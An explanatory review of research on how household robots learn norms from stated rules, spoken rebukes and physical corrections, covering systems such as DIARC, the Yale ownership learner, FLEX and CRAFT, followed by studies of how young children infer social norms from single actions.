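Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that stated norms and 135 that didn't. It recognised all 100 and wrongly found norms in four of the others. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. However, Olson and Forbus had made sure the sentences included every pattern the program was built to recognise, so the test is weak evidence of how well it would understand people talking at home.

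This program can accept a norm after hearing it once. It assigns 0.9 of its belief to the stated norm and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, which gives an interval of [0.9, 1]. It accepts a norm when the interval's midpoint is at least 0.9, and here the midpoint is 0.95. If a second speaker says the opposite, the intervals for the norm and its opposite both become roughly [0.47, 0.53], and the program accepts neither.

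The arithmetic gives the wrong result when people change their minds. Suppose Casey has twice told the robot that it may vacuum the study, and now says, "Do not vacuum the study."

- The two permissions leave 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 uncommitted, so together they put 0.99 on "optional".
- Combining this with the prohibition gives 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for "optional", 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for "impermissible", and 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 uncommitted.
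- The contradictory combinations drop out, and dividing by the remaining total of 0.109 gives "optional" an interval of [0.91, 0.92].

The robot still treats vacuuming the study as allowed. The method gives the same result whatever order the statements come in, so it counts Casey's new decision as one statement against two. This is a reasonable way to work out what a community thinks, but a bad way to take instructions from Casey.

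### When people change the rule

The same group later built a system in which order matters. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, imagine a woman called Karli who says, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she adds, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." The system keeps both statements with their times and works out what Karli currently allows:

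- If a later permission falls within an earlier prohibition, it creates an exception. The husband can hear about the prescriptions but nothing else.
- If a later prohibition covers everything in an earlier permission, it cancels the permission.
- If a prohibition covers only part of a permission, it wins for that part, whichever came first.

The designers also have to choose a default for actions Karli has never mentioned. They suggest forbidding sensitive actions, such as sharing personal information, and allowing simple ones, such as walking. The system then makes Karli's permission a precondition of any plan that needs it, so the plan runs only if the system can prove that she would allow the action.

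Olson and colleagues proved that these rules never make the same action both permissible and impermissible. They also tested SocialBot, a chat agent that uses the system, on 1,536 short artificial dialogues, and it answered correctly every time. The dialogues covered every kind of conflict between two statements, but all of them were about sharing people's likes and dislikes. SocialBot also has no body, so it never has to recognise physical objects such as a shoe.

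The second rule could cause trouble at home. Suppose Karli repeats "Do not share my medical records" as a reminder. This is now the latest statement and it covers everything, so it would cancel her husband's exception. A human assistant would probably take it as a reminder and keep the exception. Wrongly refusing her husband is the more cautious mistake, but it would still be a problem if he were at the pharmacy trying to collect her prescription.

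The system also doesn't act on requirements. When Karli says, "You must share my health conditions with my children," it records that it may tell them, but it never sets out to do so. *RoboSafe* (2025) has a format that can express some requirements. Each rule has a trigger, a response and a maximum number of steps between them. For example, a rule could require the robot to close the fridge within three steps of opening it. RoboSafe looks up the rules that match each action before the robot takes it, monitors what follows, and adds the response to the plan if it is missing.

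### Changing an instruction halfway

People also revise their instructions while the robot is already working. In *Do this instead*, Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022) taught DIARC to handle these revisions. Their robot is driving to one desk when it hears, "Actually, go to the Alpha desk." It looks for eleven expressions that often mark a change of mind, including "actually", "sorry", "I mean" and "oops". It also checks that the sentence resembles the previous instruction, so it doesn't mistake "Wait for me to give you the block" for a correction.

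The new instruction may be incomplete. If the robot is supposed to retrieve a block from the Alpha desk and hears "Actually, use the Beta desk," it has to work out which part of the original instruction to replace. Because a desk is a location, the robot changes the location and keeps the block.

The robot's next step depends on how far it has got. If someone is still teaching it a task, it removes the mistaken step from the task so that it won't drive to the wrong desk first every time. If it has started the task but changed nothing around it, it stops and follows the new instruction. If it has already changed something, it may have to undo the change. In one demonstration, a robot arm had already put a soda on a plate when the operator asked for a different meal that didn't include soda. The robot compared the plate with the new order, made not(on(plate, soda)) a goal, took the soda off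 and started again.

To see whether people would interpret such corrections the same way, the researchers gave 30 participants 36 instructions each. Their choices matched DIARC's in 997 of 1,080 cases, or 92%. Agreement was lowest, at 79%, for relative movements such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead", where DIARC first undoes the original move.

A robot that is polishing shoes on the table when it first hears the shoe rule needs this ability to undo. If it only stopped polishing, the shoes would still be on the table, so it has to make removing them a goal. But Thierauf and colleagues point out that a robot can't unbreak an object or take back something it has said, so for a norm like Karli's, the robot has to check before it acts.

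The system handles people correcting their own instructions, not people objecting to the robot's behaviour. "Don't, that's Casey's," said about a mug, looks nothing like "Clear the table," so it would probably fail the resemblance test. The two kinds of correction also differ in how long they should last. Someone who asks for fries instead of grapes probably means only this meal, but Casey will expect the robot to leave the mug alone next week too.

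### Language models as interpreters

Hand-written language rules limit what all these systems can understand. The 2017 version of DIARC accepted seven types of sentence. Any guest would understand "We're not really a shoes-on-the-table family", but it fits none of the seven. Olson and Forbus say their largest problem is handling a wider range of language. Language models largely solve this problem, and robot designers now use them to interpret instructions. The designs differ in how much else the model does.

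The most conservative design uses a language model only to translate. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a system in which an agent built in Soar, a long-established cognitive architecture, controls the robot and learns about its surroundings. The language model turns speech into symbols for the agent and the agent's symbols back into speech. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) argues for such a combination on the premise that it will help people better than either part could alone. The paper proposes a research programme to test this idea, so it does not yet show that the combination works.

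*From Language to Action* (2026) describes the opposite design, an agent in a simulated household with a language model as its central reasoner. The agent needs far fewer specialised components, but its designers warn that ambiguous instructions can lead such agents to handle the wrong objects. If the norm is only another sentence in the model's input, the model can also fail to act on it, as models often did in the NormAct simulations even when the norms were stated.

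Between these two, a system can turn a plain-language rule into a separate monitor. *LabGuard* (2026) does this for laboratory robots. One of its rules reads, "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." LabGuard converts this into a form with several fields:

- type of rule: chemical incompatibility
- substances: hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient of bleach)
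- actions: pour, transfer, mix
- severity: high

If the robot's controller then proposes a transfer that would mix the two, the monitor blocks it. The sentence doesn't mention hydrochloric acid or pouring. A parser that matched only its literal words would not have recognized the acid or counted pouring as mixing, so the robot could have poured one substance into the other.

Language models can also supply norms that people don't think to state. In *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning*, Scheutz gives the example of a machine that takes wood from the neighbour's to build a fence. People don't mention such norms because any human helper already knows them, but an explicit system has them only if someone has entered them.

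The same chapter notes that teaching one connected machine could teach them all. This would help spread household norms, but could also send them to robots in places where they don't apply. A robot in a shoe repair shop shouldn't receive the rule about tables, so the robot that shares the rule would have to include the household as part of the context.

When a language model translates a rule into a formula, formal guarantees begin only after the translation. A checker can prove that a plan obeys the formula, but not that the formula is what the person meant. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, calls this translation step a critical bottleneck, because a planner will carry out a wrong formula exactly as written. Some systems restrict the model to valid formulas, but these can still have the wrong meaning.

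Take "Don't go into the bedroom until Casey is up." The obvious translation uses the standard "until" of temporal logic:

¬in(bedroom) U up(Casey)

This formula requires the robot to stay out until Casey is up, but it also requires Casey to get up eventually. A planner that can sound an alarm could therefore wake Casey to satisfy it. The correct translation uses a "weak until", which also allows Casey to stay in bed. The two operators differ by a single symbol, and the checker can't detect that the wrong one was used because it only checks plans against the formula it is given.

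*T3 Planner* (2025) guards against translation errors by having annotators who know formal logic check Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations of the instructions. Few households have someone who can do this, and even a good translator will eventually make mistakes. If it gets 95% of rules right and a family teaches the robot 40 rules, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, assuming the errors are independent.

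Checking can still remove other kinds of error. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a language model proposes plans and repairs them until a formal checker accepts one. A separate constraint can veto an action that the robot predicts will break a norm, and substitute a safer one. EvoPlan infers its norms from records of earlier robot runs, not from instructions, but a taught norm could be used the same way. The model can then propose a wide range of plans because the checks will reject bad ones, but they won't catch a mistranslated task.

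Translating the rule once also saves time later, because comparing a planned step with the stored rule takes a computer very little work. A robot run entirely by a language model has to reconsider the rule whenever it might apply.

Another advantage of an explicit rule is that people can inspect it. When the robot in Frasca and colleagues' study did a squat and left its arms in the air, the instructor asked it to describe the steps. The description included no instruction to lower the arms, so he added one. A robot could describe its norms in the same way before relying on them. Casey could object to "I'll stay out of the bedroom until you're up, and I'll make sure you get up" without knowing temporal logic. But the robot must produce this description from the stored formula, because if the language model only rephrases Casey's original sentence, the description will sound right even when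 the formula is wrong.

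## What general rule lies behind "don't do that"?

A robot that hears "shoes stay off the table" has its rule in words. A rebuke doesn't state one. Suppose a robot reaches for Casey's blue mug and someone says only, "Don't!" At least five rules would explain the objection. They all forbid this reach, but they disagree about what the robot may pick up tomorrow:

| Possible rule | Casey's blue mug | Housemate Blake's blue cup | Casey's white plate | A blue bowl nobody owns |
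|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave this mug alone | forbidden | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Leave Casey's things alone | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| Leave owned things alone | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| Leave blue things alone | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Not now | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The table varies only the objects and the time. The speaker may also have objected to the robot touching the mug, lifting it or taking it to the sink, and the rule may apply to everyone or only to the robot. Combining these possibilities gives 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 possible rules for a single word.

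The possible rules behind a correction differ in scope, meaning the actions, objects, people, places and times they apply to. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of the table, and hears, "Not there." The household may want to keep drinks away from the laptop or away from the edge. If someone later moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the robot could put the glass in the original spot under the first rule but not the second.

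A rebuke may also be advice rather than a norm. "Don't" said over a mug of boiling tea is advice that expires when the tea cools. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025) points out that an unfamiliar order such as "Don't *dax*!" could be either advice or a rule. In one of the paper's experiments, American adults passed on a lesson about imaginary creatures who dislike purple berries because they find them icky. Some people received only an order, such as "Don't eat the purple berries", while others also received the reason. Those who received only the order rated the berries 1.25 points more forbidden on a six-point scale. People therefore tend to hear a rule when nobody gives them a reason, and a robot that copies this tendency will turn some temporary advice into permanent prohibitions.

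Several rebukes together narrow down the possible rules. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an island with two made-up groups. About a third of each group wore a hat or a ribbon. A video then marked four hat-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. The rule could ban hats for everyone or only for that group. In trials with interpretable answers, participants applied the rule to that group alone 54% of the time when the group made up 20% of the island, and 43% of the time when it made up 80%.

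The size principle explains the difference. Among rules that fit the examples, each new example favours the one that covers the fewest cases. Suppose a home contains 15 owned objects, five of them Casey's, and the robot gets three rebukes, all for touching Casey's things. If every forbidden object is equally likely to draw a rebuke, the chance of these three is (1/5)³ under "leave Casey's things alone" and (1/15)³ under "leave owned things alone". The rebukes are therefore 27 times more likely under the narrower rule.

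But the rebukes a robot receives depend on what it reaches for. If it spent the morning clearing Casey's desk, all three rebukes would have concerned Casey's things under either rule, so the pattern would not help it choose between them. A robot that uses the size principle has to keep track of which mistakes it had the opportunity to make.

### Three messages in one sentence

The remark "Don't, that's Casey's!" is easier to interpret than a bare "Don't!" because it also gives a reason. The system that Tan and colleagues built at Yale has a separate kind of record for each of the three pieces of information in it:

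- Ownership: for each object and person, the probability that the person owns the object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people share things.
- Permissions: individual facts such as "picking up this mug is forbidden".
- Norms: general rules such as `forbid pickUp if ownedBy any`, where "any" means any person the robot knows about.

The norms only forbid actions, and the robot assumes it may do anything they don't forbid. The conditions in each norm come from a small vocabulary that includes an object's owner, colour and location.

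The robot is often unsure who owns something, and therefore whether a norm applies. Suppose it is 75% confident that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows about. A norm against throwing away owned things then applies to the wallet with a value of 0.75. If this value exceeds a threshold set by its user, the robot leaves the wallet alone. Otherwise, it throws the wallet away.

### Four ways to change the rules

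The system has four procedures for revising its norms. Two respond to examples and two respond to rules that someone states:

1. **Cover a forbidden example.** Someone forbids the robot to pick up Casey's mug, and no existing norm explains why. The system starts with the broadest possible rule, "never pick anything up", and searches for conditions to add. It wants a rule that still forbids the mug but catches as few permitted objects as possible. If the robot already knows that it may pick up the unowned blue bowl, "if it is blue" does worse than "if it is Casey's".
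2. **Uncover an allowed example.** The robot has a norm against picking up owned things, and Blake lets it take a pencil. The system looks for a narrower version of the norm that includes the pencil but few objects known to be forbidden, such as "if it is Blake's". It cuts this piece out, which leaves a norm about everyone else's things.
3. **Refine a stated rule.** Someone says, "Don't touch Casey's things," but Casey has previously let the robot take a plate from the sink. The system adds conditions to the new rule until it no longer conflicts with that permission. The result might cover only Casey's things on the desk.
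4. **Subtract a stated permission.** Someone says, "You can pick up anything in the kitchen." The system narrows this permission to avoid objects that people have already forbidden, and then removes what is left from every norm it overlaps.

In each case, the system makes the change only if the new rule's error is below a set limit.

The procedure for forbidden examples also requires examples of what is allowed, because it scores a rule only by how many permitted objects the rule wrongly forbids. Before anyone has permitted anything, every rule that includes the mug gets a perfect score, even "never pick anything up". Permission to take the unowned bowl eliminates that rule and the one about blue things, but leaves both "Casey's things" and "owned things". To choose between those two, the robot needs to learn whether it may pick up something of Blake's.

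If people in a household only say "don't", this learner will therefore have a poor idea of where the prohibitions end. An occasional "yes, you can take that one" may teach it more than another rebuke.

The two procedures for stated rules rest on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that conversation is cooperative and speakers normally follow certain maxims. Two of these are to give as much information as the listener needs (quantity) and to keep it relevant. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", and leave out the condition because the situation makes it obvious. But someone who wanted to protect everybody's things would have said so. The system may therefore narrow a stated rule, but it doesn't widen it.

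When a speaker gives a reason for a correction, the rule behind it may be broader than the words suggest. Someone who says "Don't, that's Casey's!" about a mug mentions Casey only because the mug is Casey's. If it were Blake's, the same person would presumably have said, "That's Blake's." A robot that stores only a norm about Casey's things has therefore taken the speaker too literally.

### Is the rule wrong, or does the mug have an owner?

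Suppose the robot's only norm is not to pick up owned things, and it thinks a mug on the counter probably belongs to nobody. It reaches for the mug and hears, "Don't!" The robot can keep its norm and conclude that the mug has an owner, or it can keep its belief about the mug and look for a new norm.

If it trusts the norm, it can use Bayes' rule to work out what the rebuke says about ownership:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

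Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to the mug having an owner. Its norm forbids picking up any owned mug. It also assigns a probability of 0.2 to picking up an unowned mug being forbidden, perhaps because of another norm about objects in a certain area. The overall probability that picking up the mug is forbidden is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the rebuke raises the probability that the mug has an owner to 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68.

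The result depends heavily on the robot's other norms. If nothing else could explain the rebuke, the probability that the mug has an owner rises to 1. If another norm would also have forbidden the action, the probability stays at 0.3. A robot without any norm about ownership learns nothing about the owner.

The robot's conclusion also depends on the probability it started with. A robot that gave the mug only a 0.02 chance of having an owner would raise that to only about 0.09 after the rebuke, so "Don't!" alone would not be enough for it to infer that the mug belongs to the speaker.

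In Tan and colleagues' system, these starting probabilities come from an object's location, its colour and when each person last handled it, unless someone has explicitly claimed it. The system uses the probabilities to interpret rebukes, but it doesn't feed the conclusions back into its predictions or its rule learning. Doing so would count its guesses as new evidence and make it overconfident.

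However, the last person to handle an object may only have borrowed it. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) give the example in *Whose Is This?* of a child using another family member's computer. Their system gives a language model a log of who has used each object, along with each person's role and occupation, and asks people when several owners remain plausible. In a simulated home, it identified exactly the right set of owners for 98.8% of objects. *COOL* (2026) infers ownership from observed behaviour and can report it as unknown or shared when the evidence is ambiguous, but its real-world test covered only one office. A robot that started with a better estimate of who owns what would find each rebuke easier to interpret.

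The Yale system tries to learn new norms only if more than 10% of the permissions and prohibitions that people have given conflict with its current norms. Otherwise it keeps its norms and revises its beliefs about ownership. Tan and colleagues would have preferred to weigh the two explanations together, wrong norms and wrong beliefs about ownership, but they had no principled way to say how likely each possible rule was beforehand.

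If the robot reconsiders its norms only when more than 10% of its instructions conflict with them, it becomes slower to do so as it gains experience. One conflict is enough after nine instructions, but it needs 21 after 200. If the household then adopts a new rule that has nothing to do with ownership, the robot may spend weeks inferring that more and more objects have owners. Counting only recent instructions would reduce the problem.

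### How well the Yale system learned

Tan and colleagues tested the system on a simulated table with 20 coloured blocks. Five blocks had no owner, and three people owned five each. The system had to discover three hidden norms:

- don't throw away anything that has an owner
- don't pick up the second person's blocks
- don't collect red blocks

When the owner of each block was known and the system had been told what it could do with every block, its rules were right 99.5% of the time. With half of this information, accuracy was 94.5%, and with a quarter it was 78.7%. Uncertainty about ownership reduced the three figures to 88.9%, 84.2% and 76.1%. Assuming that everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time.

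The results with a quarter of the information are less impressive than they look, since a system can score well by correctly allowing things while missing many prohibitions. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false prohibitions, was only 0.52. Tan and colleagues read the rules the system had learned from few or uncertain examples and found that many differed considerably in meaning from the real ones. As with the mug, many rules fit a small set of examples, and a robot can often behave correctly with the wrong one.

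In a second test, the system had to learn while it worked. It tried to collect all 20 blocks, or throw them all away, and received a correction after every mistake.

| Task | Mistakes with learning | Mistakes if it assumed everything was allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect everything | 6.30 | 8.75 |
| Throw everything away | 6.32 | 15 |

The gain is much larger for throwing things away because 15 of the 20 blocks had owners, so the system had many chances to apply what it had learned. But its simulated teacher was unusually helpful, catching every mistake, giving the right answer, and naming the owner whenever ownership mattered. The system also concluded that it had been right whenever the teacher didn't correct it, which is unsafe with busy or polite people.

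The researchers then installed the system on Baxter, a two-armed research robot, and filmed three demonstrations. In one, Baxter was clearing a table and was about to throw away a red object when its user said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter stopped and also left the other red objects alone, because it correctly predicted that they belonged to the same person. An observer could easily mistake this for a rule about red things, since Baxter's behavior would reveal the difference only when somebody else put a red object on the table.

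Next, a second user told Baxter to throw away one of the first user's objects. Baxter refused and apologised. The second user then claimed that the object was exclusively his, and Baxter threw it away. Baxter still had a norm protecting the first user's things, but after a single unsupported claim it no longer counted the object as one of them.

In the remaining demonstration, Baxter learned a norm from examples alone. People forbade it to pick up three blocks that had owners and allowed it to pick up one that didn't. It then refused to pick up another owned block. The permission mattered because the three prohibitions would also have fit a rule against picking up any block.

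The system can express four of the five rules about the mug. It can't express "not now" because its norms can't refer to time. For the same reason, it can't represent borrowing, where the owner stays the same but someone else may use the object until Friday. It also learns norms only for its own actions and has no method for choosing between norms that conflict.

### Which features of the situation mattered?

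Another approach doesn't look for a rule. The robot scores each possible movement by measuring certain features of it, such as how close it comes to a laptop, and weighting them:

R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + …

Here τ is the movement, each φ is a feature the robot measures, and each θ is that feature's weight. The robot chooses the movement with the highest score, so a correction is evidence that its weights or features are wrong.

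Physical corrections are as ambiguous as spoken ones. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. This also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so the person could have wanted any of these changes. Bajcsy and colleagues had earlier proposed updating only the feature that changed most, which reduces unintended learning but can still pick the wrong feature.

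Ngui and colleagues instead let the person correct the scene. The robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges virtual objects until the movement is acceptable. If moving the laptop solves the problem, the robot's posture can't have been the cause.

They tested this with a cup next to the laptop, where only the laptop mattered. None of their models could identify the laptop from corrections to the robot's movement alone, and all of them learned to avoid the area where both objects had been. When the researchers moved the laptop and left the cup where it was, one model learned roughly the right preference. Given suitable examples, some models could also learn to avoid the laptop only when the robot was carrying an open cup. However, the researchers produced all the corrections themselves, so it isn't clear whether ordinary users would think to teach this way.

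The same method could help with Casey's mug. If someone swaps it for an identical mug that nobody owns and is happy for the robot to reach for that one, the problem was ownership, not colour.

Words can often single out a feature with less effort. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to revise the robot's list of features after a correction. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee and its list includes the distance to a wooden bowl. The user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX then considers three edits:

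1. ADD: if no feature on the list accounts for the remark, it adds one, here the distance to the laptop.
2. GENERALIZE: the language model infers the purpose of the remark and broadens features to match it. "Laptop" becomes "electronic devices".
3. MASK: it removes features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to the bowl.

The robot learns the weights separately, from demonstrations of good movements.

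In simulated navigation tasks, a score of 1 meant the best possible path and 0 the worst. When the robot only needed to broaden a feature, FLEX scored 0.91, compared with 0.59 for a method that could only add features and 0.70 for one that could only remove them. When it needed all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99 and the other two scored 0.69 and 0.83. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once was less reliable than FLEX, with scores of 0.72 and 0.78 on the same two tasks.

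In separate tests of each edit operation, the error rate was 8.6% for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for masking. Every correction goes through all three, so if the errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would produce at least one bad edit.

Some of these errors would be hard to notice. In one of the study's examples, a phone lies so close to the laptop that a robot avoiding the laptop also avoids the phone. The user says, "Good, don't spill on my laptop." The robot still has no feature for phones, and nobody finds out until the laptop is gone and the robot carries coffee over the phone. Similarly, a parent who sees a robot leave Casey's mug alone for a month can't be sure what it has learned.

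Twelve people tried FLEX and the two single-edit methods by typing corrections to a simulated robot arm. They rated FLEX higher on task performance (p = .035), understanding what they meant (p = .006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = .047) than the method that only added features. Ratings for FLEX and the method that only removed features differed significantly only on understanding (p = .031). Ratings for ease of use and collaboration did not differ significantly.

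This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers chose the preferences that participants had to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and a language model can easily guess those. FLEX relies on that common sense, which the researchers acknowledge breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If Casey doesn't mind coffee near an old laptop but is very protective of the wooden bowl, FLEX may broaden the wrong feature and remove the right one.

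### Costs and prohibitions

A weighted feature, unlike a rule, adds a penalty that the robot can accept when avoiding it would be worse. If passing over the laptop adds 5 points and each second of detour adds 1, the robot will take a four-second detour but not a six-second one. This is reasonable for many preferences about movement, but not for someone's property. The robot shouldn't take Casey's mug just because every other mug is at the far end of the kitchen. A designer could make the penalty enormous, but then the robot might take absurdly long detours to avoid a minor risk.

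A list of features also has no obvious way to represent who is allowed to do what. For example, Casey may pick up the mug, Blake may not, and the robot may if Casey asks it to.

Features are better than rules at expressing degrees. "A bit further from the laptop" is easy to represent as a change in weight but awkward to write as a rule, since there is no natural cutoff for "too close". FLEX doesn't yet take advantage of this. It uses corrections to work out which features matter, but not how much they matter, so "stay *even further* away" has no effect on the weights.

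Some corrections involve no words at all. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 physical corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it moved objects into place. They treat each correction as a set of comparisons between movements. V stands for how good the person thinks a movement is:

- After the person steps in, the movement they choose is better than what the robot was about to do: V(chosen) > V(planned).
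- Before the person steps in, the robot's movement gets steadily worse: V(xₜ) > V(xₜ₊₁) at each moment t until the correction.

The comparisons assume only that the person improved the movement, not that they made it ideal. This assumption is sensible for norms too. If someone grabs Casey's mug from the gripper and puts it on the nearest shelf, the robot shouldn't conclude that the mug belongs on that shelf.

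Comparisons from after the correction were particularly useful for inferring where the person wanted the object, while those from before it were better for predicting when the person would intervene. Wang and Fitzgerald also tried assuming that the movement improved for a while before getting worse, but assuming a steady decline gave better predictions. A model that combined the two kinds of comparison did well at both tasks, including for people whose corrections it hadn't been trained on.

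Nobody has yet used these learned values to control a robot, so the study doesn't show that they would reduce the need for correction. The values also describe only how the arm moves relative to a goal. A robot with such a model might predict that Casey is about to grab its arm but be unable to represent whose mug it is holding.

### Combining rules with memories

A robot can also keep several possible rules and use later feedback to choose between them. In CRAFT, the robot starts with about 1,800 candidate rules for a given table. They concern the colour or kind of an object, its position, whether a place is free and whether some other object is present. After someone accepts or rejects a placement, the robot multiplies each rule's weight by 0.95 if the rule predicted the verdict and by 0.05 if it didn't, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

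In the glass of water example, suppose the robot first gives equal weight to "away from the laptop" and "away from the edge". The first "Not there" doesn't change the balance, because both rules predicted it. The next day the laptop is in the middle of the table, the robot puts the glass near the edge again, and nobody minds when asked. The laptop rule now has 95% of the weight, and a second answer like that would raise it to 99.7%. The edge rule keeps a little weight, so it can recover if someone answered carelessly or the camera gave the wrong position for the laptop.

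CRAFT learns only from placements that the robot completes. If the robot drops a glass on the way, CRAFT treats this as a physical failure and doesn't change the rules. Without this distinction, a robot with a weak grip might conclude that glasses aren't allowed on tables.

The robot also stores individual verdicts. If it has a verdict on the same action in an almost identical scene, it uses that verdict. Otherwise it combines the predictions of its rules, its stored verdicts and a simpler statistical model, giving more weight to whichever has predicted people's verdicts better so far.

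Zhang and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated tables. In new situations, the combined system made 12.4 wrong placements per 100 jobs, compared with 15.1 for a system with memory alone. When situations often recurred, the figures were 6.9 and 9.4. In a related experiment with recurring situations, a version with rules but no memory did slightly worse than memory alone, so both parts seem to be needed.

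The researchers had removed the true rule and others of its kind from the 1,800 candidates, so the robot could never find it. The approximate rules it found still helped. This is good news for home robots, whose designers can't anticipate every rule, but it also means that improving behaviour doesn't prove a robot has understood the rule.

In a smaller simulated test, Zhang and colleagues compared CRAFT with an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol that could look up past examples and edit its own written rules. CRAFT completed 96 of 120 jobs acceptably and the agent completed 94, although seven of the agent's failures were timeouts. The agent chose 9 wrong actions, compared with CRAFT's 13. But writing rules in plain language doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the NormGym simulations, Li and colleagues found that language models often added unsupported rules to the norm they were supposed to learn.

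CRAFT had the most trouble when the hidden rule changed without warning. In recurring situations, it kept relying on verdicts from before the change and did slightly worse than the system with memory alone. Deleting an old "yes" when someone rejected the same action in a matching scene helped, but closed only about 5% of the gap to a system that knew the new rule. The robot can't tell from one surprising "don't" whether the household has changed its mind, made an exception, or had a different rule in mind all along.

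## Why do children take a single example as a norm, and should robots?

Young children learn norms from about as little evidence as a robot gets. Partington and colleagues cite research suggesting that parents rarely explain moral rules to young children, and mostly say "No!" or "Don't!" Yet by about age three, children follow rules and tell others off for breaking them.

To study what children take to be a norm, psychologists have a child watch an adult do something, then have a puppet do it differently, and record whether the child objects. Objections are better evidence than imitation, because a child who copies an adult may want to please them or may just like the action. A child who tells a puppet "It doesn't go like this!" seems to think that the puppet is bound by a rule too.

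### The puppet who played it wrong

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds with made-up games. In one, "daxing", an adult used a bat to push a block across a polystyrene board until it fell into a gutter. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid in, but treated this as a mistake. A hand puppet called Max then announced that he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In a control version, the adult presented both methods as equally good, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

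Three-year-olds used normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", more often when Max made a mistake. Two-year-olds showed this difference only when the count also included simple commands like "Take the stick!"

In a second study, 24 more three-year-olds learned a game played with building blocks. Max then used the blocks for ordinary building. The children objected far more often if he had said he was joining the game than if he had said he would rather build. They had learned that the rule applied to the blocks only within the game. A robot needs to make the same distinction to understand that "no phones" applies during dinner, not whenever someone is in the dining room.

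### One action, no teaching

The adult in these games had named the action and pointed out the mistake. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) removed both cues in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*. They divided 64 three-year-olds into four groups. The adult either performed for the child, using the child's name and making eye contact, or sat at a separate table and ignored everyone. He also seemed either to know the objects well or to be improvising ("Huh, what's that?").

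Children objected to Max's alternative in an average of 2.47 out of four tasks when the adult had seemed to know the objects, and in 1.13 when he had seemed to improvise. Whether he had performed for them made no difference. Even among children who had copied the adult exactly, those who had seen the knowledgeable adult objected more often (70% of the time against 42%), so they were not simply defending what they had done themselves.

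Children sometimes objected even when the adult was improvising, so the next experiments tested how little evidence a child needs to infer a norm. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, ran two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. In the first, a woman took unfamiliar objects out of her own bag. In the second, she took junk out of a rubbish bag, laughed at it and did something pointless, such as dragging a piece of bark with a hooked branch. Max, who had been "asleep", then dragged the bark but held the branch differently. The table shows the average number of tasks, out of four, in which children objected.

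| How the woman acted | Objects from her bag | Junk from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately, for the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Deliberately, by herself | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident ("Oops!") | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Schmidt and colleagues use the term "promiscuous normativity" for children's tendency to see a norm in a deliberate action even when nothing suggests there is one. They don't think children do this with every action. The actions in the experiments had no obvious purpose, which may have made them look like "how we do it".

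The result is striking but not very strong. After watching the woman play with junk by herself, children objected only about 20% of the time. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy to object, but the researchers also counted fairly mild remarks as objections, such as "Like this!" or, to the adult, "He does it differently!"

The study's main statistical test compared accidents with both kinds of deliberate action together, but its most surprising claim depends on only one kind, shown in the middle row, where nobody was teaching. In a simple t-test on the published averages, the difference between that row and the accidents falls just short of significance in both experiments. The effect is probably real, since both differences are in the same direction, but nobody seems to have repeated the rubbish-bag experiment exactly.

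### Does teaching matter?

According to the theory of natural pedagogy, from the psychologists Csibra and Gergely, children take signals such as eye contact or hearing their name to mean that an adult is about to teach them something. They then treat what follows as general knowledge, not as something that this adult happened to do. But children objected no less after watching the adult who ignored them, which suggests that they don't need these signals to infer a norm.

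But teaching may affect how firmly children believe in a norm. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) had 48 three-year-olds watch an adult dax, either for their benefit or at a separate table. Five puppets then daxed the other way, one after another, so the children saw more and more evidence that the adult's method wasn't a norm.

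The two groups objected equally to the first puppet. With the second, children who had received a demonstration used normative language in an average of 0.42 out of two tasks, compared with 0.13 for the others. From the third puppet on, there was no detectable difference. The effect is small, since teaching made the children hold on to the norm for about one puppet longer, but Butler and colleagues had predicted the difference at the second puppet, which makes it more credible.

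### Could the children be reasoning well?

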